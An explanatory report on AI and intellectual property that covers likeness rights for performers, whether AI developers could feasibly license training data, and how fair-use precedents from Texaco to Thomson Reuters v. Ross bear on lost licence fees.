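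The bill was not yet law in June 2026, and on 1 September the U.S. Department of Justice still described federal protection as something Congress should consider. The administration had recommended this in March, in a national AI policy that proposed a federal framework against the unauthorised distribution or commercial use of AI-generated replicas. The federal government therefore broadly agrees with Blanchett about faces and voices. It agrees with OpenAI about books, since the same policy states that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law.

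Performers in Britain are in a weaker position because English law has no general right over one's own image. The singer Rihanna won a case against Topshop over a T-shirt with her photograph on it, and the Court of Appeal upheld the result in 2015 because shoppers might have thought she had endorsed the shirt. Performers may be unable to stop a replica that nobody takes for an endorsement.

On 30 November 2026 the actors' union Equity published an open letter asking the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, for new "personality rights" over voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman signed it. The A.V. Club reports 5,000 signatures from Equity members. *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* (Bryant, 2026) reports more than 6,000 signatories, perhaps because that figure includes non-members.

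The letter calls for these rights for everyone, including politicians and members of the public, and cites sexualised videos of women as well as the threat to actors' jobs. It also accuses AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works to train their models". Personality rights would not stop this training, because a developer could respect every actor's likeness and still train on their films.

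### Parody, news and biography

A legal rule of "ask me first" would give people a veto over a great deal of speech about them, although the idea is appealing as a moral principle. Politicians could block satire that mocks them, and the subjects of biographies could block unflattering ones.

Olivia de Havilland tested this at 101, when she sued the network FX for portraying her without her permission in the television series Feud. In 2018 a California appeals court threw out the case. It held that the First Amendment protects such portrayals, and that the people in them cannot veto how a filmmaker depicts real events. Blanchett benefited from the same freedom when she played Katharine Hepburn in The Aviator, a role that won her an Oscar.

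The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, argued in *Hara v. Netflix* (2025), an amicus brief to the same California appeals court, that film and television producers rely on clearly defined First Amendment protections when they use people's likenesses.

The NO FAKES Act addresses this in two ways. The right it creates covers only highly realistic, computer-generated replicas, so an actor playing Hepburn would not need anyone's consent. The Act also makes exceptions for news, commentary, criticism, satire and parody, and for documentary or biographical works, which may include some fiction. A biographical work loses its exception if it gives the false impression that the person took part. Replicas in sexually explicit material get no exception.

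These exceptions answer most of the objection in principle, but many disputes would never reach a judge, because a website can protect itself by taking down any video it receives a complaint about, even a parody. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that Hendrix lists among OpenAI's supporters in the copyright case, opposes the bill partly for this reason. The problem seems real for both imitators and satirists, since the software that sorts complaints can have trouble distinguishing a convincing fake from a good parody.

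### One campaign or two

The best reason for combining the two subjects is that performers experience them as the same thing. A company takes Lopez's audiobook without asking and trains a model on it, and the model then reads advertisements in her voice. It would be odd to tell her that these are two unrelated injuries, one of them to her publisher. The subjects are also linked in practice. The material for a clone usually comes from a film or recording, so a developer that has to license recordings will find it harder to collect voices unnoticed. Even so, the actors in Lehrman allege that a small snippet of audio is enough to make a clone.

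The best reason to keep copyright separate from rights over a face or voice is that they involve different owners, harms and remedies. If a publisher whose books OpenAI copied has lost anything, it has lost money, and a licence fee can make up for that. A clone can make Lopez appear to endorse a product she despises. She may want to stop that whatever fee she is offered, and the audiobook company's permission should not count as hers. Blanchett's slogan at the registry's launch, "Your identity is your IP", blurs this difference, because companies routinely buy and sell intellectual property (IP) without consulting the person who created it.

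The two kinds of rights also differ in who supports them. OpenAI is fighting the authors and publishers over training, but it supports the NO FAKES Act. It repeated its support in an October 2025 joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, including CAA, after users of its video generator Sora had made unauthorised clips of Cranston. A campaign for likeness rights can count on the support of OpenAI and the federal government, but faces opposition from both if it also demands licences for training.

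## Whether AI companies could license what they train on

According to Ray, the coalition rejects the idea that licensing copyrighted works for AI training is "impossible". But people have used that word, or words close to it, for three different claims:

- Developers cannot build a good model without copyrighted works.
- Developers cannot get permission for enough of those works.
- Permission would cost more than developers can afford.

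A company could be wrong about one of these and right about another.

### Where "impossible" comes from

In written evidence to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, made public in January 2024, OpenAI wrote that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Its reason was that copyright covers almost everything people write, including blog posts and forum comments. OpenAI could be right about this and still be able to license the works it needs, because a licensed book is still under copyright.

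In October 2023, Microsoft told the US Copyright Office that getting consent for the amount of data a model requires was "not feasible", even where a developer knows who owns each work. Sag's amicus brief also makes a claim about permission, calling licensing "at internet scale" impossible.

The companies used milder language about licensing in their motions to Judge Stein. OpenAI (2026) does not use the word "impossible" in the licensing part of its motion against the authors. It argues that the cost of arranging licences "would vastly exceed the marginal benefit" of the works, even if a developer licensed them in groups. Microsoft (2026) calls a duty to negotiate licences "an enormous barrier to innovation". Fischer says the industry's position is that a licensing system would be "too cumbersome". All of these descriptions present licensing as expensive and slow, which is easier to defend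 than calling it impossible.

### Whether models need copyrighted works

OpenAI estimates that a useful language model requires hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words. Microsoft states that the training sets developers have disclosed for leading models grew from 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 2023 to about 18 trillion by late 2024. It argues that only the internet has that much text on so many subjects.

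In June 2025 researchers from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and several universities released the Common Pile, a collection of text that is either out of copyright or openly licensed by its owners for anyone to reuse. They trained two small models on it, which performed about as well as models of similar size that Meta had released in 2023. The experiment shows that developers can build a competent model without taking anyone's work against their wishes, but not that they could build a leading one this way. Much of the Common Pile is also still in copyright, so the experiment doesn't contradict a literal reading of OpenAI's sentence to the House of Lords.

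The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2026) makes a narrower argument. For the purposes of that motion, the plaintiffs accept that OpenAI needed huge amounts of text but deny that it needed theirs. They say both companies acknowledge that they could have built a working model without *Game of Thrones*.

This is slightly at odds with the authors' other claim, that developers will pay "top dollar" for books. If OpenAI can do without a book, it can also decline to buy it. The authors reply that training on better prose produces models that write better, and that OpenAI sought out books for this reason. That seems right, if incomplete. A developer may not need any particular novel but still be willing to pay for a few hundred thousand good ones.

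### What AI companies have already licensed

Fischer notes how heavily American film, television and music have relied on licensing, which is the background to the coalition's case. Most of the published figures on AI licences come from the authors, who count more than 120 publicly disclosed agreements between content owners and AI companies. They also put the industry's spending on books at "well-north of $1 billion", but that figure includes compensation for past training as well as new licences. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors could account for all of it.

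The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, calls the market for licensing training material "robust" in its amicus brief. The table lists some of the better-known deals. "Display" means showing users extracts or summaries in answers. Many of the sums come from press reports, since the parties rarely publish them.

| Parties | Date | Payment | What the deal covers |
|---|---|---|---|
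| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | Reportedly more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits | Training and display |
| Informa, owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, with Microsoft and others | 2024 | More than $75 million in the year | Training |
| Lionsgate and Runway, which makes video models | September 2024 | Undisclosed | Training a model for the studio's own use |
| HarperCollins and, reportedly, Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, split between author and publisher | Training |
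| Washington Post and OpenAI | April 2025 | Undisclosed | Display |
| New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | Reportedly $20–25 million a year | Training and display |
| Universal, Sony and Warner with Klay, a music start-up | November 2025 | Undisclosed | Training |
| Several news and magazine publishers, through Microsoft's content marketplace | February 2026 | Varies with use | Display |

The Times's deal with Amazon is probably the most useful to the coalition, because the best-known plaintiff sold a training licence to one of OpenAI's competitors while it was suing OpenAI. HarperCollins is a good example of consent because it asked its authors individually. One of them, the comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith, publicly refused.

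Other deals are weaker evidence than they look, because letting ChatGPT summarise this morning's news is different from licensing a publisher's archive for training. OpenAI lists more than 20 publications as partners since 2023 in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It describes them as using AI to reach new audiences and build new products, but doesn't say which of them licensed their work for training.

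Microsoft adds that a developer may sign a licence just to avoid the cost and risk of a lawsuit, and some probably did. But OpenAI agreed to license part of the Associated Press's archive in July 2023, when no news publisher had sued it and five months before the Times did.

The most relevant evidence is not public. The authors' motion describes licences that OpenAI and Microsoft negotiated for books. Stein can read the details, but the published version blacks out nearly all of them. OpenAI mentions its commercial partnerships only in a footnote, where it predicts that the plaintiffs will cite them and promises to respond "in due course".

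Each seller in the table also controls a large catalogue. By contrast, the individual authors in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a similar case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, alleged that none of them had licensed a book for AI training and that nobody had asked them to. Meta had looked into licensing books in 2023. One of its executives later testified that a number of fiction publishers turned out not to hold the necessary rights, which belonged to their authors.

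Even a large catalogue may not be enough on its own to train a model. A year after Lionsgate's deal with Runway, TheWrap reported that the studio's library was too small to build the kind of model the partners wanted.

### Collective licensing

Radio stations get the right to play millions of songs through a handful of contracts. A station buys a blanket licence from ASCAP, which represents about a million songwriters, composers and publishers, and similar licences from BMI and two smaller bodies. ASCAP estimates how often stations play each song and divides the money accordingly. If ASCAP and a station cannot agree on a price, a federal judge in Manhattan sets one. This kind of collective licensing is the best precedent the entertainment industry can offer for AI training, because the buyer doesn't have to negotiate with each rights holder.

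Music also has a way of dealing with owners who can't be found. In 2018 Congress provided for the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which since 2021 has given streaming services a single licence covering the songs they stream, even when the songwriters are unknown. The services gave the collective $424 million in old royalties they couldn't match to owners, and it has been looking for those owners since.

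Several organisations have begun to offer something similar for AI. STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, launched a licence for training music models in September 2025. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center, which has long sold businesses permission to photocopy articles, announced an AI training licence in March 2025. The Human Consent Foundation's brief cites this licence as proof that developers can buy text in bulk. The RSL Collective has similar plans for websites.

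But these bodies can license only the works of people who have joined them. No American organisation represents writers, let alone people who post on forums, as comprehensively as ASCAP and BMI represent songwriters. Some Nordic countries get round this with extended collective licensing, under which the law lets a body that represents enough owners of a certain kind license the works of the others too, unless they object. The United States has no such law for text. Authors who jointly set a price could also violate antitrust law, which is one reason Congress might have to act. In its filing in support of OpenAI, the United States (2026) mentions possible legislation on collective rights systems.

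The licensing schemes with the widest coverage are also the furthest from what the Foundation means by consent. For example, once a songwriter has let someone release a recording of a song, she can collect royalties from streaming services but cannot refuse them a licence.

### The argument that licensing cannot scale

Microsoft sets out the most detailed case against licensing. A developer needs works by millions of authors, each of whom acquires a copyright as soon as she writes something down, without registering it. These authors are scattered, hard to identify and expensive to negotiate with one at a time. There is no settled method for valuing a particular piece of training data. Microsoft calls the existing deals "sporadic" and notes that even the plaintiffs' expert described the market only as "on its way to being established".

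Books are relatively easy to license because they usually name their author and publisher. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion* (2026), filed in its motion against the news publishers, explains that the company trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl's index, which covers billions of web pages. One of those pages might be a 2009 forum thread about repairing a washing machine, to which forty people contributed under invented names. Each probably owns the copyright in what they wrote, but nobody registered anything or expected to be paid, and the forum may have closed. To get permission for the whole thread, a developer would have to find all forty people for perhaps 3,000 words.

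Even a willing buyer and seller may not find a deal worthwhile. OpenAI argues that any single work is an "infinitesimally small part" of the training data. If a thread adds a fraction of a cent to the model's value, emailing its authors costs more than the thread is worth. OpenAI cites a 2014 decision by another Manhattan judge, who found no potential market for licensing lawyers' court filings to legal databases because arranging the licences would have cost too much.

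This argument is strong for the forum thread but much weaker for a publisher. OpenAI extends it to "groups of works", but a single contract with News Corp covers the archives of several newspapers, and OpenAI presumably thought that contract was worth signing. OpenAI can answer that it was paying to display the articles or to avoid a lawsuit, but then it needs to show this for each deal.

Some websites have already solved part of the forum problem. Reddit's users own their posts but give the company broad rights over them when they sign up, and in 2024 Reddit licensed the posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year. Google didn't have to deal with millions of people individually, but nobody asked those people about the license.

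The other objection is that licence fees would hamper competition. The United States warns that "only the largest technology companies might have the capital" to pay them, and Microsoft, one of the largest, makes the same point. Smaller companies are divided. PayAuthors reports that some AI start-ups sided with the authors and publishers, while Hendrix lists Engine Advocacy, which speaks for start-ups, among OpenAI's supporters.

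How much licensing would keep out new companies depends on how sellers charge. A flat fee of $100 million would exclude nearly everyone. A small share of revenue would cost a new company little, and music licensing bodies often charge radio stations this way. But a start-up would still have to negotiate the licences, with fewer lawyers than a large company like Microsoft has.

### The cost at the price Anthropic paid

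The settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic is the closest thing to a public price for a very large number of books. Authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the judge gave preliminary approval that month. The settlement covers 482,460 books, or about $3,100 each before lawyers' fees, usually rounded to $3,000.

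The next table applies $3,000 to collections of different sizes.

| Collection | Number of works | Cost at $3,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Books OpenAI used to train GPT-1, its first model of this type | 7,000 | $21 million |
| Books in the Anthropic settlement | 482,460 | about $1.5 billion |
| Pirated copies Anthropic downloaded, including duplicates | 7 million | $21 billion |
| Articles the news publishers accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of taking | 10.8 million | $32 billion |
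| A small part of the web | 1 billion pages | $3 trillion |

For comparison, Microsoft's capital spending, much of it on data centres for AI, was about $88 billion in the year to June 2025. The half-million books would have cost less than 2 per cent of that. Seven million would have cost about a quarter, a large expense but possibly manageable if the company could spread the payments over several years. A billion web pages would have cost 34 times the year's capital spending.

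It makes more sense to price text by length than to charge as much for a web page as for a book. OpenAI mentions that the newspapers' works in the case include a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, which is clearly worth less than $3,000. If an average book has 100,000 words, the $3,000 a book that Anthropic paid is about 3 cents a word. At that rate, two trillion tokens, or roughly 1.5 trillion words, would cost $45 billion, and 18 trillion tokens would cost about $400 billion. A real training set would cost less because it contains duplicates, works out of copyright and text whose owners ask for nothing, but these totals give an idea of the scale.

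Whether AI companies could afford to license web text depends on the price. At 3 cents a word, a 500-word web page costs $15, so a billion such pages would cost $15 billion. At the 1.5 cents per crawl in the Really Simple Licensing example, the same pages would cost $15 million, though few publishers would sell training rights so cheaply. Ordinary web text has no market price, so nobody can say with confidence whether licensing it would be ruinous or cheap.

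### Why the settlement is a poor guide to a licence price

Anthropic's settlement ended claims over its past conduct, required it to destroy the pirated files and gave it no licence to train on the books in future. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, so Anthropic paid mainly for the piracy.

The threat of penalties also shaped the sum, and a publisher negotiating an ordinary licence can't make that threat. A US court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a company has wilfully infringed. For 482,460 books, the range is $362 million to $72 billion, and Anthropic settled much nearer the bottom.

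The settlement also left out most of what Anthropic had downloaded. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number, and its owner had to have registered the copyright in time. Those rules and the removal of duplicates reduced seven million copies to fewer than half a million books. A licensing system for training would also have to deal with the books that didn't qualify.

HarperCollins got $5,000 a book for only three years, although the points above might suggest that real licences would cost less. That deal covered selected non-fiction titles, and a buyer of millions of books would expect a discount. Licences would probably cost from hundreds of dollars to several thousand a book, and the richest developers could afford a large library even at the high end. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour in Kadrey but called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers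 would stop the technology. He wrote that developers will find a way to pay for the works if they need them as much as they claim.

### Counting agreements instead of dollars

The number of agreements is a harder problem than the price. In 2011 Barbara Stratton published *Seeking New Landscapes*, a study for the British Library of what it would take to clear the rights in 140 books from 1870 to 2010. Finding and contacting the owners took an average of four hours a book. The researchers could not identify or find an owner for 43 per cent of the books that were probably still in copyright.

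At four hours per book, searching for the rights holders of the books in the Anthropic settlement would take one person about 965 years. Doing the same for seven million books would take 14,000 people one year and, at $50 an hour, cost around $1.4 billion. That is affordable, since it is about what Anthropic paid to settle, and AI agents could now do much of the searching. But neither agents nor more researchers could do much about the 43 per cent, because a developer can't buy permission from, say, a publisher that closed in 1974 without leaving a record of who inherited its rights.

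Shared records help a great deal with the rest. The British Library study also tested ARROW, a European system that combined library catalogues with the databases of collecting societies, and using it took less than five minutes a book. If authors and publishers had a body like ASCAP, the developer's work would shrink further, to signing a few contracts. The body would search for the owners and could pay them as they turned up.

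Even five minutes a page is too long for the web. A billion pages would take 83 million hours, or about 42,000 people working for a year, and most of those workers would be looking up people who have never heard of a licensing body. Deals with large publishers and platforms such as Reddit would cover some of these pages, but not personal blogs, dead websites or small forums.

The evidence therefore refutes the general claim that licensing training data is "impossible". AI companies have licensed books, news and music for training, sometimes at prices a large developer can easily afford, and collective licensing could extend this to owners who are too small to negotiate alone. The evidence does not refute the narrower claim that nobody can get permission from every owner in a collection of billions of web pages. Whether a leading model needs such a collection is unsettled. OpenAI and Microsoft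 could leave out whatever they couldn't license, but their training data would then be less varied, and it is not publicly known how much worse their models would be.

Congress could close the remaining gap in licensing with a licence like the one for streamed music, which also covers works whose owners can't be found. A collecting society could then hold money for someone who explained in 2009 how to fix a washing machine, but it still wouldn't know whether that person would have agreed to the use.

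## Whether a possible licence counts against fair use

An AI company that could have bought a licence did not necessarily need one. Under fair use, a critic may quote a novel even if its publisher would gladly sell her permission. The coalition's claim that licensing is workable therefore hurts OpenAI and Microsoft only as part of a longer argument:

1. A market for training licences exists or is likely to develop.
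2. A company that trains without a licence deprives the owner of a fee, and the law treats that loss as harm under the fourth factor.
3. The harm outweighs whatever is new or useful about the purpose of the copying.

Published reports attribute only the claim about the market to the coalition. The rest of the argument is reconstructed from court decisions and the plaintiffs' filings, and may not appear in this form in the coalition's brief.

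The existing licensing deals support the claim about the market fairly well for books, news and music. It is much less clear that a lost licence fee counts as harm.

### Eight photocopies at Texaco

The most helpful precedent for the coalition is American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, decided in 1994 by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. Stein has to follow that court's decisions.

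The oil company Texaco employed several hundred research scientists, who photocopied journal articles for their files. Scientific publishers sued. To keep the trial manageable, the two sides agreed to focus on one scientist chosen at random, Donald Chickering, who had copied eight articles from the Journal of Catalysis.

The publishers could not show that they had lost many subscriptions, but Texaco could have paid for the copies through the Copyright Clearance Center. The Second Circuit ruled for the publishers by two votes to one, and the lost licence fees were a major factor in its decision. The judges counted only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets, so that owners could not claim money nobody would plausibly have paid.

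The resemblance to AI training is close in some ways. A market that is "likely to be developed" need not be mature, so Microsoft would gain little by showing that training licences are still rare. The authors suing OpenAI point out in their *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) that the same Copyright Clearance Center now licenses works for AI training.

The main difference is that Chickering copied articles to read later, which is what the publishers sold them for, whereas OpenAI copied text to train a model.

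### Why the argument can go in a circle

Suppose a publisher says it will charge reviewers $50 for each sentence they quote from its new novel, and a critic quotes ten sentences without paying. The publisher has lost $500 only if the critic needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. If lost fees always counted against fair use, copyright owners could defeat it simply by offering licences.

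Judge Dennis Jacobs made this objection in his dissent in Texaco. He argued that a market for photocopying licences would not fully develop unless courts rejected Texaco's fair use defence, yet the majority was rejecting the defence partly because of that market.

The majority accepted that the reasoning risked being circular, but answered that it would be circular only if the chance to pay always ruled out fair use. They treated that chance as one consideration among several, and thought it sensible to consider copying "less fair" when there is a convenient way to pay and "more fair" when there is none.

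One practical reason a possible licence can count against fair use is that fair use sometimes allows copying that everyone would welcome but nobody could arrange. If it takes a week to find the owner of a photograph worth five dollars, requiring permission means that nobody uses the photograph. Once a licensing body can grant permission in a minute, that reason for fair use disappears. OpenAI argues that licences would cost more to arrange than the works are worth, and the coalition replies that they would not. Both arguments fit this reasoning well.

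Even so, the Texaco majority's reasoning remains partly circular. AI companies buy training licences partly because they do not know how courts will rule. If Stein held that all training was fair use, some of them would stop paying, and if he held the opposite, many more would start. The 120 or so public deals show that some owners can sell licences, but they also reflect the buyers' guesses about future rulings.

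### The limit for transformative uses

In 2006 the Second Circuit limited when lost licence fees can count against fair use, in Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley. The publisher Dorling Kindersley wanted its illustrated history of the Grateful Dead to include seven concert posters and tickets whose copyrights belonged to the Archives. The two sides couldn't agree on a fee, and Dorling Kindersley printed the images anyway, much reduced, along a timeline of the band's career.

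The Archives had clearly lost a fee, since it had named a price and the publisher had tried to negotiate. It had also licensed images to others. The court still found no harm that counted against fair use. It considered the use transformative because the posters had originally advertised concerts and now served as historical evidence. The judges held that an owner cannot block such a use by offering to sell licences for it.

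The court has since applied the two precedents to several digital services. The table shows what it decided about lost fees.

| Case | What the defendant did without a licence | Did lost fees count? | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texaco (1994) | Photocopied journal articles for its scientists | Yes | No |
| Bill Graham Archives (2006) | Printed small concert posters in a history book | No | Yes |
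| Authors Guild v. HathiTrust (2014) | Let readers search scanned library books for a word and see the page numbers | No | Yes |
| Authors Guild v. Google (2015) | Let readers search scanned books and see short extracts | No | Yes |
| Fox News v. TVEyes (2018) | Let paying customers search television broadcasts and watch clips of up to ten minutes | Yes | No |
| Hachette v. Internet Archive (2024) | Lent scans of whole books online | Yes | No |

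In HathiTrust, the court stated the rule more strictly than in Texaco, counting a lost licence fee against fair use only when the use substitutes for the original. A list of page numbers, for example, does not substitute for a novel.

TVEyes is the most useful of these later cases for the plaintiffs. The court thought the service was at least somewhat transformative, because it let customers find the few minutes of television they wanted among thousands of hours. But the service also showed them those minutes, and the judges took the fees that customers paid TVEyes as evidence of what Fox could have charged. Lost fees can therefore still count against a service with a transformative purpose if it also delivers the owner's work.

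Under these precedents, evidence that licensing is feasible is not enough by itself to show that OpenAI harmed anyone. Stein first has to decide how different training is from the ordinary uses of a book or article, and whether it produces something that substitutes for the original.

### Google's scans and Warhol's portrait

The defendants' preferred precedent on the purpose of the use is Authors Guild v. Google. Google scanned millions of books in full without asking their authors. It let people search the books and see "snippets", short extracts around the search term. Judge Pierre Leval, who had ruled against Texaco as a trial judge in 1992, wrote the opinion that found this to be fair use.

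Leval thought the search tool highly transformative because it gave people information about books rather than the books themselves. The authors suing Google also argued that it was depriving them of fees they could charge companies for searching their books. He answered that copyright does not give an author the exclusive right to provide that kind of information, so they had no right to those fees. He accepted that an author might lose a few sales to snippets, for instance when a reader wanted only a date, but said this would count against fair use only if it had a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market.

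OpenAI can argue that its models, like Google's search tool, keep the copied text hidden and give users something else. The authors reply that a search index cannot write a novel. Google's tool could send a reader to a bookshop, but a language model can produce a romance for someone who might otherwise have bought one.

The Supreme Court strengthened this reply in 2023 with Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith. In 1984 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed her portrait of the musician Prince to Vanity Fair for $400 so that Warhol could base one illustration on it, but he made a series. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to print another picture from the series, and Goldsmith received nothing.

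The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. Warhol had changed the look of the photograph, but both pictures served to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. The Court treated transformation as a matter of degree, to be weighed against the commercial nature of the use. It also required a reason for copying the particular work, especially when the copy might replace the original in the market.

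The ruling makes it easier for Stein to reject a claim that a new technology is automatically transformative, but it does not settle how broadly he should describe the purpose of training. OpenAI's purpose can accurately be described either as learning how language works or as building a product that writes for money. The first has little in common with selling novels, while the second is much closer to it.

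The weighing becomes easier once Stein has made that choice. Texaco lost, and its purpose was hardly new. TVEyes also lost, even though its purpose was somewhat new. But the Second Circuit has not yet ruled against a use it considered highly transformative solely because of lost licence fees.

### How Bartz and Kadrey treated lost fees

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on the use of books to train generative AI, and neither accepted lost licence fees for training as harm.

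In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup called training "spectacularly" transformative. The parties disagreed about whether a licensing market for training could work, and he did not resolve the dispute. He held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to such a market even if one developed.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria started from the circularity problem. Every plaintiff in a fair use case has lost the licence fee for the use at issue, so counting it would favour owners every time. He concluded that fees for a transformative use do not count. He was otherwise sympathetic to authors, and thought that training on their books without permission would be illegal "in most cases" for a different reason.

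These rulings count against the coalition's argument, though Stein does not have to follow them. If Alsup is right, the coalition's evidence about licensing is irrelevant. But both judges relied on their finding that training was highly transformative, which Stein could reject.

### The Copyright Office's answer

The US Copyright Office came much closer to the coalition's position. In a pre-publication report on AI training released in May 2025, it concluded that unlicensed training should count against a developer under the fourth factor where licences are available or likely to be feasible. Where the obstacles to licensing cannot be overcome, it said, there is no working market to harm, and the factor may favour the developer.

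Under this approach, the truth of the coalition's factual claim would settle the question of lost fees, and the answer could differ between kinds of work. A developer might need to pay for a publisher's novels but not for a forum thread whose forty authors nobody can find.

The approach gives too little weight to Bill Graham. Dorling Kindersley could easily have bought a licence from an owner who was offering one, and the Second Circuit still refused to count the fee against fair use. The feasibility of a licence matters under Texaco, but the court has not treated it as enough on its own.

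The report is also not binding. The U.S. Department of Justice has told Stein that the Office's views on market harm deserve no deference, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. The department was objecting to a different part of the report, on competition from AI-generated works, but its point about deference applies equally to licences.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

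The first appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training sided with the copyright owner on 29 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling came from the Third Circuit in Philadelphia, so it may persuade Stein but does not bind him.

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The contractor used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to write the questions. Ross's users never saw a headnote, because the finished search engine returned only passages from the opinions.

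In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in the Thomson Reuters case, wanted a jury to consider the fourth factor, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters meant to license its headnotes for training, according to the law firm FKKS. Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, withdrew much of that decision and held that the effect on "a potential market for AI training data" was enough.

That is nearly the proposition the coalition needs. But Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, objected that Bibas had repeated without qualification an old Supreme Court remark that market harm is the most important factor. The Court later stressed the importance of purpose too.

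Lawyers watched the appeal for a ruling on training licences. After the hearing in June 2026, the law firm Sterne Kessler suggested that the judges might recognise an emerging market for training data even if no established market existed.

The decision supports the coalition less than this suggested. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court said it rejected fair use because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, Brinsa (2026) likewise attributes the result on the fourth factor to Ross building a substitute in Westlaw's own market.

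Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court as also finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI was "rapidly developing". Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever such a market exists, which goes well beyond the court's stated holding. The article is also unreliable in places. It describes the Third Circuit as affirming the ruling in Bartz, a California case outside that circuit's authority. Even if the quotation is accurate, the court was considering lost fees after finding the copying barely transformative, which is consistent with both Texaco and Bill Graham.

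The Ross decision may matter more for how the judges treated the first factor. They focused on the product Ross meant to sell rather than on the training, and found the use "minimally transformative, at best", as Brinsa reports. Ross could have written its questions from ten million court opinions that anyone may copy. It used the headnotes because they saved time, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

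The authors can similarly argue that OpenAI could have built a working model without their books. But Ross copied one company's summaries to compete with it, while OpenAI trained on text of almost every kind to build a general-purpose system. Ross's software also generated no new text. The court emphasized that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases soon.

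### What OpenAI and the authors argue

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that news publishers lose nothing that copyright protects when a user learns facts from ChatGPT instead of the Times. OpenAI's expert found no effect on the traffic of the publishers whose readers he could track individually.

OpenAI also describes the articles at issue as "literally, old news". More than 95 per cent of the Times articles in the case predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds appeared before 1981. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to extract articles from the models. They had some success with fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works, and recovered on average less than 4.4 per cent of the text of those works. OpenAI notes that the plaintiffs in the Google case lost even though their researchers recovered 16 per cent of a book.

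These are good answers to a claim about lost readers, but they do not address lost licence fees. A newspaper's report on a 1941 baseball game probably brings in no subscribers today, but an AI company might still pay for an archive that contains it. For very old articles, such fees could be a large part of their remaining commercial value. OpenAI's argument about the cost of arranging licences and its claim that training is transformative do address lost fees.

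The authors argue that lost licence fees are a reason for the fourth factor to favour them, independent of any lost book sales. They rely on Texaco and on the Internet Archive decision, in which the Second Circuit required the defendant to show that its copying did not harm the market. They argue that if OpenAI wants to keep copying, it can use the licensing schemes that now exist, as the court told Texaco.

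Each side left a difficult precedent out of its September motion. The authors do not cite Bill Graham, and OpenAI does not cite Texaco in its motion against the news publishers. The authors have an indirect answer to Bill Graham, because they deny that training is transformative at all. They quote OpenAI's former policy director and other internal evidence to show that the company expected its models to replace human writing. They say this distinguishes the case from Bartz and Kadrey, where the judges saw no such evidence.

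The brief also cites one of Stein's own decisions. In 2001 he considered a BBC programme on Irish politics that had used a copyrighted song, and wrote that "equally informative non-infringing alternatives" would weigh against the broadcaster. The brief compares OpenAI's position to the broadcaster's, since OpenAI could have trained on other text.

A workable licence might help the plaintiffs here too, by giving OpenAI a lawful way to obtain the same books. But the Supreme Court held in 1994, in a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", that nobody needs permission for a use that is otherwise fair. An available licence therefore does not always defeat fair use.

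The Copyright Alliance instead argues in its amicus brief that training is not transformative, and that even if it were, that would not decide the outcome. TVEyes gives the second point some support. But to win on lost fees alone, the plaintiffs would probably have to persuade Stein that training is at most modestly transformative.

### The Justice Department's separation of training from output

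In its statement of 1 September 2026, the Justice Department asked Stein to judge training as a separate use from anything the model later produces, which would make the plaintiffs' task harder. On this view, training can't replace a book or article because the public sees nothing during training. If a model later reproduces an article, a court can deal with that output separately.

The department illustrates the point with Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It argues that if training and output were a single use, she would have owed Hemingway damages whenever she published something of her own.

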